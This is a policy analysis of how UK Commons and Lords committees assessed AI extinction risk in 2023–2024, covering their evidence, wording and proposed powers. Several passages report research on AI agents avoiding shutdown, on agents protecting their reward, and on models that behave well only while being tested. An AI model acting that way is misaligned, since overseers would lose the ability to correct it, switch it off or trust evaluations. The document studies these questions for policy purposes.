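Metcalfe sided with her. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that everyone was calling for legislation, but "people are not giving us that answer" when asked what it should contain (Q781). Cohen had answered that question in January, with Metcalfe present, by proposing rules for long-term planning agents. Metcalfe might reasonably have thought the proposal unworkable, but it was more specific than anything in the White Paper.

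Clark said that the Covid pandemic had taught governments to prepare for unexpected threats, and that with AI "we do not know precisely where the threat is going to come from" (Q778). He used this argument to ask for a formal review of regulators' powers, though the same reasoning could also justify preparing for loss of control without first settling how likely it was. Munby said that the department was already going through the regulators systematically, and that the work was continuous.

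Rebecca Long Bailey asked about the institute. Donelan said it had tested some existing models and would be ready for the next ones, and offered the committee a private demonstration (Q782–783). Long Bailey then asked about conflicts of interest. Munby said Hogarth, who was unpaid, had agreed to give up all his investments connected with the taskforce's work and would gain nothing from any rise in their value since his appointment. This partly answers, in his case, the suspicion that people who warn about AI stand to profit from it. But the department would not publish a running account of the sales, and Long Bailey observed that the committee would just have to take its word (Q784–787).

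### Who was not asked

After the interim report, the committee questioned no independent scientist about extinction at a public hearing. The inquiry page of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee lists regulators as witnesses on 25 October, including Dame Melanie Dawes of Ofcom and Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority. The only later witnesses it lists are Clifford, Mian, Donelan and Munby.

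Graham Stringer told Donelan that most of the people members had spoken to in the United States in September were "quite relaxed about the development of AI". The exceptions were academics at Harvard and elsewhere, who worried about the few people controlling the technology companies rather than the technology itself (Q799). Metcalfe had earlier cited Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told members that AI was a tool and that existing regulation covered almost everything (Q748).

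These conversations may well have influenced the committee, but they are poor evidence about the risk of extinction. Someone can be relaxed about AI in general without having considered Cohen's argument, and neither Stringer nor Metcalfe said that anyone had put it to the Americans. Cohen had defended his view on the record, while the Americans' doubts were reported second-hand by MPs who seemed to welcome them.

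Bengio would have been an obvious witness. Clifford, Mian and Donelan all cited him as an authority, and he had signed the extinction statement in May. Because he was advising the institute, the committee would also have needed a witness with no role in government, preferably one who disagreed with him, such as his fellow prizewinner Yann LeCun. The committee never heard the arguments on both sides, although the Government's own discussion paper had described the risk as hotly disputed.

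### The February 2024 response

On 6 February 2024 the Government published its response to the consultation on the White Paper. Computer Weekly reported that the Government still planned to rely on existing regulators but would consider legislation if gaps appeared. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Clark was pleased that ministers would now carry out the analysis of regulatory gaps his committee had requested in August.

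The important change for extreme risks was that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology now discussed highly capable general-purpose systems separately from particular uses of AI. It spent some ten pages on the case for "new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI systems". In the White Paper, ministers had wanted to regulate what people did with AI, but they were now considering duties that would depend on what a system could do, whoever used it.

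This brought them closer to the Oxford witnesses, who had wanted rules on how developers build AI as well as on its uses. But a duty based on general capability did not match Cohen's test. It could apply to a powerful system that only made predictions, which he would have exempted, and miss a specialised long-term planning agent.

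## The final report of May 2024

In its final report of May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a position on extinction risk, a dispute it had described but not settled in its interim report. The committee wrote in paragraph 209 that the Government's initial assessment of existential risks, "high impact but low probability", "appears to be accurate".

The committee said that regulators should concentrate on "here-and-now impacts" when they apply the principles in the White Paper. It said existential risk should mainly be a job for the national security apparatus, with support from the AI Safety Institute (paragraph 210). If the risk came to look more acute, governments should discuss it at international meetings such as the AI safety summits (paragraph 211).

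The committee wrote in the report's summary that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored". This statement is about timing, whereas paragraph 209 is about probability. The committee had much better evidence about timing, but a danger can be distant and still likely, so that evidence does not establish the claim about probability.

### Where the evidence came from

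Paragraphs 205 to 208, which lead up to the verdict, have seven footnotes. One cites the committee's interim report. Three cite Government documents, namely the White Paper, the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit and a progress report from the AI Safety Institute. Two cite the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and one cites an article in *The Times*.

None of them refers to any of the inquiry's 33 witnesses or its written evidence. The passage omits Osborne and Cohen, whom the committee had quoted under the same heading nine months earlier, as well as Whittlestone, Moulange and the two sceptics from the newsletters. The committee was therefore checking one Government document largely against others.

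The Government documents do not support the word "low" either. In its progress report, the institute had set out plans to test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive people and create more powerful models, but these plans contained no estimate of the danger. The committee took only the two forms of loss of control, gradual and deliberate, from the discussion paper. Officials had also written there that the likelihood of loss of control was controversial. Many experts thought it very low, while many others feared it was "a real possibility". The committee left out this passage, which is reproduced in the forum post *UK government publishes Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, although it was the part of the paper most relevant to the question the committee was about to answer.

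The only scientist named in the passage is Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The committee quoted his call for a treaty requiring developers to build an off-switch into their software. Russell wanted governments to agree the treaty before they lost control of the technology, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI could soon start ordering assassinations* (2023).

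The committee wrote that he had made this call "in light of findings", which it cited to the scientific report, that AI agents might seek power. But his remarks appeared in *The Times* in September 2023, eight months before that report. He may well have known the underlying research, but the committee made the connection itself. Its interim report had similarly made Osborne seem to endorse a statement that did not yet exist when she gave evidence.

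It was also odd to quote Russell before endorsing the Government's assessment. In May 2023 he had complained that ministers favoured a light touch on AI even though civil servants had warned of an existential threat, as reported in LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023).

The findings quoted alongside his proposal for an off-switch include the suggestion that AI agents might avoid "being deactivated". Cohen had made the same objection in January 2023, when Metcalfe asked about pulling the plug. An off-switch would have to work against a system that had a reason to stop anyone using it. The committee quoted the proposal and the findings in one sentence but did not comment on this difficulty.

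### What the scientists had written

The committee's best source was the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Yoshua Bengio chaired it and 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The UK Government provided the secretariat, but the scientists controlled the content. They had about six months to write it and took no contributions from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest.

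It came out on 17 May 2024, six days before the committee agreed its own report. The committee had held its last hearing in December, so its staff must have added this material late. They may have drafted the verdict on probability before they saw it, though no published document shows whether they did.

The committee quoted the scientists' conclusion that the worst outcomes could include mass unemployment, terrorism and "even humanity losing control" of AI systems. It also quoted the next sentence, in which they said there was "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are". In the following paragraph, the committee endorsed the view that their likelihood was "low".

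Bengio and the other contributors had discussed loss of control at greater length earlier in their report, and divided expert opinion into three camps. Some experts thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it unlikely but so severe that it deserved attention. The last view is almost exactly the White Paper's position. The contributors did not choose between the camps, and said the disagreement was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for working out how likely loss of control was, or when AI would have the necessary abilities.

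They did find broad agreement that the AI systems of the day were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind. This agreement supports the committee's statement that existential risk was not an immediate concern, but it provides little evidence about the more capable systems that companies were trying to build.

The findings about seeking power came from mathematical models of idealised agents. For example, an agent might reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off, and have a choice of three others if it stays on. If its goal is picked at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it will do better by staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on gives it a choice of 99 outcomes, the proportion rises to 99 in 100. Staying on keeps more options open, which makes most goals easier to achieve, so the agent has a reason to stay on even if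 it does not value survival for its own sake.

The result depends on choosing the goal at random, which developers do not do. They try to train systems to accept correction, which in this example means aiming for the one goal in four that favours being switched off. The contributors made the same criticism and said there was then only weak evidence that such behaviour would appear in realistic conditions. Cohen's argument does not rely on random goals. He had tried to show that training by reward would itself lead a capable agent to protect its reward.

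The committee quoted the finding about seeking power but omitted these reservations. It also omitted the contributors' remark that permanently losing control of some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. They noted that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for years without bringing down the internet. The omitted points would have supported the committee's case for "low", so haste is a more likely explanation than a wish to play down the danger.

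### From "no consensus" to "low"

The verdict is easiest to defend as a cautious working assumption. The committee wrote that the Government's assessment "appears to be" accurate, and described its own answers to all twelve challenges as provisional. Policymakers have to plan before scientists agree, and "low" is a moderate choice when some experts say "implausible" and others say "likely". In the next sentence, the committee said that governments should keep consulting experts in view of what was at stake, so it was not using "low" as an excuse for doing nothing.

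A second point in its favour is that the scientists disagreed about loss of control, while the committee was judging existential risk. Extinction through loss of control requires more to go wrong than loss of control alone, so it must be less likely. If the chance of losing control were 10%, and one such loss in ten led to extinction, the chance of extinction by this route would be 1%. Someone could accept that experts were divided over the chance of losing control and still reasonably call the chance of extinction low.

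The committee made neither argument and gave no reason for its verdict. The evidence it had just quoted supports the conclusion that nobody knew the probability, not that the probability was low. If three engineers inspect a bridge, and one says it is safe, one says it will probably fall and one says it is unlikely to fall, their disagreement gives the owner no reason to believe the third over the others.

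A policymaker also cannot ignore the worried camp merely because it may be wrong. If the committee had given this camp a one-in-twenty chance of being right, and had taken "likely" to mean 60%, the chance of losing control would have been 3% (0.05 × 0.6), even assuming it could never happen if either of the other two camps was right. If one loss of control in ten led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be 0.3%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a person can strongly doubt the worried camp and still arrive at a risk too large to ignore.

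The committee could instead have written, without changing its recommendations, that experts disagreed, that nobody could reliably measure the risk, and that the Government should prepare for it anyway.

### How low is "low"?

The word also covers a wide range of probabilities. The UK has about 69 million people, so a 0.1% chance of extinction means 69,000 expected deaths in the UK, and a 1% chance means 690,000. Expected deaths are a statistical average. Most probably nobody would die, but there is a small chance that everyone would. These figures exclude people in other countries and everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

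The UK Government already had a scale that could have made the word more precise. Its *National Risk Register* (2023), the public version of a classified assessment, scored the likelihood of 89 emergencies from 1 to 5. The last column below shows what each band would mean if it described human extinction.

| Score | Chance of the event | Expected UK deaths if the event were extinction |
|---|---|---|
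| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 138,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 138,000 to 690,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 690,000 to 3.45 million |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 3.45 million to 17.25 million |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 17.25 million |

Officials have not consistently used "low" for any one of these probability bands. They put the chance of a national electricity failure at 1% to 5% and called it low, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Elsewhere in the register, they described every risk in the underlying assessment as "relatively low likelihood", including those with a chance above 25%. But the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) labels a 5% to 25% chance of a pandemic "High". Reading "low" as anything below 5% would be fairly close to official usage, but a risk in that range could still mean more than three million expected deaths.

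The scale for harm is even less suited to extinction. Any emergency that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths. A 0.2% chance of killing 1,000 people means two expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance of extinction means 69,000 in the UK.

The committee's verdict could be true over five years but badly misleading over a century, and the committee, like the White Paper, gave no period. Officials assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years, and attacks over two. A 1% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% in any five years, which would get the lowest score. A 1% chance in every five years adds up to about 18% over a century. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years covers all existential catastrophes, not only those from AI. Even that works out at about 0.9% per five years if the risk is constant, which would score 2.

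The register contains no score for AI. Officials classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency, and left it to a separate process. That process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025, whose four pages on AI contain no estimate of likelihood and no mention of extinction or loss of control. In February 2026, in an answer headed *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the science department's own AI risk register did include loss of control, but he gave no figure.

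The register's method would probably have excluded extinction in any case. Officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes highly unlikely versions of an event. This is sensible for floods, because a somewhat smaller flood calls for much the same preparations, but it works badly for a risk that matters mainly because of its most extreme version. The committee could usefully have borrowed the register's confidence ratings, which reflect the quality of the evidence behind each score. Rating the risk as "low probability, with very little confidence" would have summarised what the scientists had written more accurately.

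### Who would be responsible

In the interim report, the committee had shifted its focus from a threat to human life to national security without much explanation. Building on that shift, the final report divided responsibility between regulators, who would deal with present harms, and the security apparatus, which would assess and respond to existential risk.

There is a good case for part of this. Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority have no particular expertise in whether an AI system might escape human control. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also thought that regulators were already short of money, and called the £10 million the Government had announced for their work on AI "clearly insufficient". Making them responsible for the risk of extinction as well might have meant that they did neither job properly. Security officials can also handle secret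 information about models and about other countries' plans.

But the committee did not say which agency it meant, what that agency should produce or who would check the work. This matters because it also wanted governments to "engage with experts". Most of the relevant experts work in universities and companies, and they cannot correct an assessment that they are not allowed to read.

The arrangement also gave the study of the danger to the AI Safety Institute, separate from the regulators with enforcement powers. Regulators can fine companies and sometimes ban products, but the committee told them to focus on other matters. The institute had said that it would not take responsibility for decisions about releasing models, and the committee's scheme still gave nobody a clear legal power to stop a dangerous release.

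The committee's conclusions on a separate challenge, the "black box" problem, made the institute's task look harder still. It said that people would have to accept that some AI models could not be explained, and that regulators should prioritise testing what the models produced. It added that a "human in the loop" might not be an adequate check on a powerful model, a more sceptical view than Adrian Joseph of BT had offered in February 2023.

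Testing outputs is reasonable for a model that sorts job applications, because its mistakes show up in the results. It is much less reliable for a system that can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. In paragraph 206, the committee noted that the institute would be looking for models able to "deceive humans", but it did not consider how such models would affect a policy of judging AI by its outputs.

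### Models the institute could not test

The part of the report with the most practical value for extinction risk is in paragraphs 88 to 92, outside the twelfth challenge. There the committee examined whether the AI Safety Institute was getting access to models before their release, as companies had agreed at Bletchley. Politico had reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed this, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. When MPs asked Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, in the Commons that month which models the institute would test, she did not say. In May the institute published results for five models, all already available to the public.

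The committee did not treat the report of refusals as established. It said that if the story was true, it would undermine the institute's mission, and asked the Government for precise information:

- which unreleased models the institute had tested, how, and what it had found;
- whether developers had changed their models as a result, or had declined to;
- which models the institute had been unable to obtain, and why;
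- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification.

These questions are much more exact than anything in paragraphs 205 to 211. A minister could answer each of them, and MPs could tell whether the answer was complete.

The institute's access to models also bears directly on the committee's judgement that the risk is low. Such a judgement needs regular checking when the technology is changing quickly, and the committee had given the institute a supporting role in that work. An institute that could examine only released models would learn about new abilities at the same time as everyone else, too late to prevent a disaster caused by a model's release. The committee did not make this connection. It discussed access as a matter of public trust and the institute's mission, more than 100 paragraphs before it discussed extinction.

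Publicly naming a company might have embarrassed it into cooperating. The committee also recommended that the next Government be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved inadequate, but it did not ask for a law specifically requiring access. A developer's refusal to let the institute test a model would have been strong evidence that those commitments were inadequate.

### If the danger grew

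In paragraph 211, the committee considered that its verdict might stop being true. It recommended international discussions "should the acuteness of existential AI risk be judged to have increased", but did not say who would make this judgement or on what evidence. "Acuteness" could refer to how likely extinction was, how soon it might happen, or both. Because nobody had stated the original probability, it would be hard to show that it had risen.

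The committee could have set a better condition here, as it did earlier in the same report. There, it asked the Government to set out what would trigger a decision to legislate on AI, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also asked for a review to be laid before Parliament every three months showing whether the criteria had been met.

At the AI summit in Seoul, which ended the day before the committee agreed its report, 27 countries pledged to develop "shared risk thresholds" for the most advanced AI. Such thresholds might have helped to decide when existential risk had become more acute. The committee mentioned the pledge in paragraph 197 but did not suggest using it for this purpose.

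The recommended response is also in tension with paragraph 204, where the committee wanted future summits to set up ways for countries to discuss safety risks, but said that this should not lead to a global regime for governing AI. It was "unconvinced that such a prospect is either realistic or desirable". The two paragraphs do not contradict each other, because governments can talk without creating a regime. But together they mean that the committee wanted governments to discuss the danger of extinction if it grew, while it opposed one of the main measures they might agree on.

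The committee quoted Russell's proposal for a treaty on off-switches in paragraph 208, four paragraphs after rejecting a global regime, but did not say whether such a treaty would count as one. Perhaps it would not, since an agreement about a single danger is very different from common rules for every use of AI, and the committee may have objected only to common rules.

Its reasons for scepticism fit that narrower reading. Members thought some differences between countries' rules were inevitable, either because of geopolitics or because of "healthy economic competition". They gave the example of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that had promised to stop using Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Competition between countries may well produce better rules on copyright or medical software, but it offers no such benefit if one country's mistake could kill people in all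 the others.

The committee also needed to treat "realistic" and "desirable" separately. A treaty that was unrealistic in 2024 might become realistic if governments grew frightened enough, which is roughly what Osborne had hoped for in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Greater danger could also make a global regime more desirable. The committee could naturally have said in paragraph 211 whether it would reconsider in those circumstances, but it did not.

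### The meeting of 23 May

The committee agreed the report on Thursday 23 May 2024, the day after Rishi Sunak called the general election. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* that the committee had "rushed out" the report. The minutes list five of the eleven members: Stephen Metcalfe, who took the chair, Chris Clarkson, Tracey Crouch, James Davies and Katherine Fletcher. Greg Clark, who had led the inquiry, is not listed. The members agreed paragraphs 1 to 211 and the summary, and the minutes record no vote.

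Crouch, Fletcher and Metcalfe had questioned witnesses about the dangers of AI in 2023, and Metcalfe had called Cohen's scenario unrealistic. All five were Conservatives endorsing a Conservative Government's assessment.

The absence of a vote may mean that the five members agreed, or that they had no time to argue before Parliament dissolved. They also criticised the Government over money for regulators and demanded the names of uncooperative companies, so they were not simply protecting ministers.

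The minutes do not show who shaped the text. Someone absent on 23 May could have influenced the wording in private weeks earlier. Metcalfe chaired the meeting that day, but this is not evidence that he wrote or suggested the sentence about low probability.

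## How the Lords committee judged the same risk, and why the two differed

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, almost four months before the Commons committee agreed its final report. In the summary, the Lords committee wrote that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The Commons committee never wrote anything so dismissive. But the Lords committee also wanted the Government to have clear powers to stop companies releasing dangerous models, which the Commons committee did not ask for.

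The Lords committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, covers the media, digital and creative industries. It studied large language models and what they would probably do over the next three years, because it saw them as a "comparatively contained case study" of generative AI. Its call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. It heard 41 witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised it. In the first footnote of its report, the committee listed the Commons inquiry's interim report among the earlier work it wanted to build on and not repeat.

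### What counted as a catastrophe

The members found little consistency in how other people described AI risks, so they used the Government's scale from the National Risk Register. On that scale, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people, causes more than 2,000 casualties or costs tens of billions of pounds.

This threshold is much lower than the one writers on extinction normally have in mind. An accident that killed 1,500 people would count as catastrophic, as would a pandemic that killed 50 million.

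The Lords committee put existential risk in a separate category, outside the scale, and described it in its summary as "posing a global threat to human life". To show the size of such a threat, it cited estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths in a nuclear war between superpowers and more than 7 billion in a biological extinction event. Five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, so the category covers more than extinction. Because more outcomes count as existential under this definition, calling the risk "exaggerated" is a bolder claim than it would be about extinction alone.

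### Catastrophic risk

The members' most immediate worry was that language models would make existing crimes easier and cheaper, including cyber attacks, terrorist propaganda and the production of child abuse images. They expected the effects over three years to be minor to moderate on the scale.

The Lords committee also described ways a model might cause a catastrophe. It might help someone release a biological or chemical agent, or fail suddenly while running part of the electricity or water supply. A third possibility was that a set of AI agents could move around the internet semi-autonomously, use payment systems and improve themselves. This is close to loss of control, though the committee discussed it under cyber attacks.

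The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that catastrophes were not likely within three years but that nobody could rule them out. It cited answers from one hearing and five written submissions, three of them from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These companies know their models well, but they have an interest in reassuring Parliament about them.

Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic, but for the more catastrophic AI risks "we do not have that spelled out". The committee wrote that there was "no cause for panic" but called this gap an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how engineering advances could lead to catastrophe and what the warning signs would be.

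Two witnesses explained why language models were hard to make safe. John McDermid, professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, said that civil aviation designs its software so that engineers can find faults quickly. The committee noted that when UK air traffic control failed in 2014, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model in that way. His view counts against Sir Nigel Shadbolt's suggestion to the Commons committee that safety-critical AI should follow the example of aviation software. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said that nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden disaster is, but that AI developers could not do so. He thought they were trying to add safety to finished systems when they needed to design safe ones. The committee took up his point by asking the institute to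 encourage systems that were "safe by design".

### Existential risk

The committee discusses existential risk in paragraphs 149 to 155. In its basic scenario, people build extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain a political, economic or military advantage, and then lose control. The committee describes the same two forms of loss of control, gradual and deliberate, as the Government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, which the Commons committee also later quoted.

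Russell appeared on the same panel as Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the language-model company Cohere. The Commons inquiry had never put a worried expert and a sceptical one together to discuss extinction. Blunsom did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell agreed that such models were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence but called them "a piece of the puzzle". The models lacked, among other things, the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought a system would need in order to overcome human resistance. He could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to solve these problems.

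In the answers the committee quoted, Blunsom and Russell may have disagreed less than it appears. Blunsom was talking about language models, and Russell about what researchers might build with the help of such models. The ability that Russell thought was missing is also the one that Cohen had wanted to regulate. The Lords committee therefore heard part of Cohen's diagnosis from Russell, a senior scientist, although it never questioned Cohen.

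The rest of the evidence is weaker. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential disaster would require, but that is little guide to later systems. Owen Larter of Microsoft expected a "further maturation of AI safety" in the coming years, which is a hope about research. Members also mentioned surveys in which people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Human-level AI need not cause extinction, but a 10% chance of it within about a decade is not reassuring.

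The members concluded from this that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. They thought it almost certain that this would not happen within three years, and highly likely that it would not within ten.

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale for words that express probability. "Remote chance" means no more than 5%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The committee did not cite the scale in this passage, but its language matches, and it used another of the scale's terms, "realistic possibility", elsewhere in the report. If the committee meant the words as the scale defines them, it put the chance of an existential disaster at no more than 5% within three years but 10% to 20% within ten. The members can't have meant that, since they called the chance remote in the same sentence. They probably wanted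 to sound a little less sure about ten years than about three.

The committee's confidence is also hard to reconcile with what it had just written about catastrophic risk. It had found no warning indicators for "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities", and an existential disaster might well begin with one. If the committee could not see such an escalation coming, it should have hesitated to say it was almost certain. A reasonable reply is that wiping out humanity would require far more than killing 1,000 people, and the committee noted that the models of the day still struggled with multi-step tasks. This reply supports the three-year forecast better than the ten-year one.

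The summary goes further than the seven paragraphs it is meant to summarise, which do not contain the word "exaggerated". In them, members wrote that the threat was "highly disputed" and that there was "no consensus" about its long-term likelihood. The Commons committee did something similar in May, when it quoted scientists who had found no consensus and then endorsed the word "low".

### The charge against Government policy

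The members supported the Government's general approach and called the Bletchley summit "a significant achievement", but they complained that attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". As evidence, they gave a timeline of 2023. In April ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British capability and encourage the use of safe models. In July they disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth of AI in the UK, and by September they had also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, while its work helping public services use AI stayed with the department.

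Dame Wendy Hall, who had urged the Commons committee to keep Britain's "foot on the accelerator", told the Lords committee that the Government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". McLean disagreed, and said the work remained balanced whatever the public rhetoric. Members listed programmes that supported McLean's view, including a £400,000 competition to reduce bias and funding for university research. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, accepted that the Government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk, but said it had closed the two advisory bodies to become more agile. There is therefore good evidence that the Government's language and institutions changed, but it is less clear that it had reduced its work on innovation.

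The committee argued that neglecting industry would damage safety too. Moez Draief, managing director of the AI company Mozilla.ai, said that people often learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. This is a sensible reason to have an AI industry, but it does not show that worrying less about extinction would make the industry bigger.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave the institute a long list of new tasks and wanted ethicists and social scientists among its advisers, so "narrow" did not mean that the institute should do less.

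### Powers to stop a release

The Lords committee asked Camrose what ministers would do if the institute found a model dangerous and the company released it anyway, a question the Commons committee had not asked at its hearings. He suggested that the developer might break some existing rule and face a penalty, and said that any gap would be evidence for further regulation. Members were not satisfied, and pointed out that no safety benchmark had legal standing, that nobody was sure who would be liable, and that no regulator's powers fitted the problem.

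They called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies. The recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown that the people the Government made agreements with could change overnight. Camrose also acknowledged that there were no testing agreements with Chinese companies.

In paragraph 219 the committee recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Companies would have to share the results with the Government, which would need clear powers to:

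- make companies follow safety recommendations;
- suspend the release of a model;
- recall a model from the market or have websites take it down.

The institute would decide which models to cover, using a mix of measures such as computing power, cost and capability. Members thought capability was probably the most important and the hardest to measure. They also said that a model's ability to plan and carry out tasks autonomously using external tools might be "a particular concern", a view again close to Cohen's. They did not want extensive legislation on language models because the technology was too new, but a short law on testing would not conflict with that position.

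These powers would help against loss of control as well as misuse, if a test revealed the danger in time. So the peers, who thought fears of extinction were exaggerated, had proposed a stronger defence against an uncontrollable model than the MPs, who said that existential risk "should not be ignored".

### The two judgements side by side

The table compares the final report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee with the Lords committee's report.

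| | Commons committee, May 2024 | Lords committee, February 2024 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governance of AI as a whole | Large language models and generative AI | Differ |
| Time horizon | None given | Three years, with a less confident view of ten | Differ |
| Definition of the risk | None given; describes two forms of loss of control | A "global threat to human life"; describes the same two forms | Agree on how it might happen |
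| Likelihood | "Low probability" appears accurate | "Remote chance" | Agree that it is small; neither gives a figure |
| Experts cited | Stuart Russell, from a newspaper; the international scientific report | Stuart Russell and Phil Blunsom, from a hearing; Owen Larter; the Oxford Internet Institute; surveys | Russell appears in both |
| Body responsible | National security apparatus, supported by the AI Safety Institute | "The Government" for existential risk; the institute for catastrophic risk | Partly agree |
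| Action | Consult experts; regulators should focus on present harms | Monitor the risk without being distracted from opportunities and present harms; require tests of dangerous models | Agree on putting present harms first; differ on mandatory tests |
| What would change the judgement | A judgement that the risk had become more acute | Nothing stated for existential risk; warning signs still to be developed for catastrophic risk | Neither gives a usable test |

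The committees' views on likelihood were closer than their wording suggests. Officials have used "low" for risks of up to about 5%, which is also the upper limit of a "remote chance" on the intelligence scale. They disagreed mainly about whether to encourage people to think about the danger or discourage them from doing so.

The Commons committee's final report quoted the Lords report in paragraph 169, on the difficulty of understanding language models, and in paragraph 174, on the advantages of having both open and closed models. But it did not mention the Lords report in paragraphs 205 to 211, where it discussed existential risk. It quoted Russell there from *The Times*, although the Lords committee had questioned him on this subject. It could also have used the Lords' timeframes to make "low" more precise.

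Neither committee explained this omission. The Commons staff may have run out of time, or members may have disliked the word "exaggerated", but both are guesses.

### Subject, witnesses and method

The difference in subject explains the three-year limit, because the Lords committee chose it at the start. The difference may also explain some of the committee's optimism. Blunsom and Russell both doubted that language models alone would lead to disaster, and Cohen had told MPs that an AI that imitated people would be no more likely than they were to take over the world. A committee that asks about language models will therefore get a more reassuring answer, even from the same people, than one that asks about AI in general.

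But the Lords committee went beyond language models, the subject of its inquiry. It made a ten-year forecast, and it called "wider concerns" exaggerated without limiting the remark to those models. The Commons committee had a broader subject and more reason to look far ahead, yet it gave no date.

The choice of witnesses explains less of the difference than one might expect. Osborne and Cohen did not give oral evidence to the Lords committee, although it could easily have found Osborne, since its adviser, Wooldridge, worked at the same university and sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, which Osborne had co-founded. Their absence would matter a good deal if the Commons committee had relied on them for its verdict, but MPs named neither of them in the passage giving that verdict. The only scientist they named there was Russell, who was also the most worried of the Lords' witnesses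 on this subject.

At least three people gave oral evidence to both inquiries: the copyright lawyer Hayleigh Bosher, Hall, and Katherine Holden of techUK. Holden had appeared before the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on the same morning as Osborne and Cohen.

The Commons committee heard from Osborne and Cohen four months before the statement on extinction, while the Lords committee began collecting evidence after it, when the subject was in the news. The publicity could have led the Lords to take the danger more seriously, or it may have made them more suspicious, so the timing does not clearly explain why the committees differed.

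The Lords committee also had a better method. It separated risks by size and dated its forecasts, so anyone will be able to check in February 2027 whether a catastrophe has happened within three years. But the method can't explain why the committee was dismissive of existential risk, because the scale it borrowed stops at "catastrophic" and members had to judge existential risk without it.

### Suspicion of the companies

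The Lords committee devoted a section of its report to regulatory capture, which happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that large companies would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, also saw a very serious danger of capture. The committee noted complaints that people focused on catastrophe were dominating the debate, and that many of them had built the models.

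Members also raised this concern in the risk chapter, writing that some organisations might have an interest in "emphasising or downplaying risk". The Commons committee had briefly made a similar point in its interim report.

Stowell later came close to confirming that suspicion had shaped the committee's approach. In a House of Lords debate on 21 November 2024, transcribed as *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, she said that the technology had been subject to "quite a significant power struggle". She said members had needed to notice "where these different threats and messages were coming from" to avoid supporting a concentration of power. She was speaking almost ten months after the report was published, and did not say that suspicion had lowered anyone's estimate of the danger. Her remarks are still the best evidence for why the Lords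 committee's tone was harsher.

Suspicion of companies' motives is a good reason to write rules carefully, because a licensing system that only the largest companies could afford might protect them from smaller rivals while doing little for safety. But that suspicion is a poor guide to how likely extinction is. There were commercial interests on both sides, so anyone who discounts warnings from companies that might gain from regulation should also discount reassurance from companies that might lose from it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and Blunsom and Larter worked for companies that sell AI, whereas Russell was a university professor.

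### The summit, the election and the membership

The summit took place during the Lords inquiry and is the last entry in the committee's timeline of Government policy. Members were evidently reacting to ministers' new emphasis on safety. Greg Clark had reacted similarly, so the summit seems to have influenced both committees in the same way. The Lords committee reported three months after the summit, when the complaint was fresh, which may have made its wording sharper.

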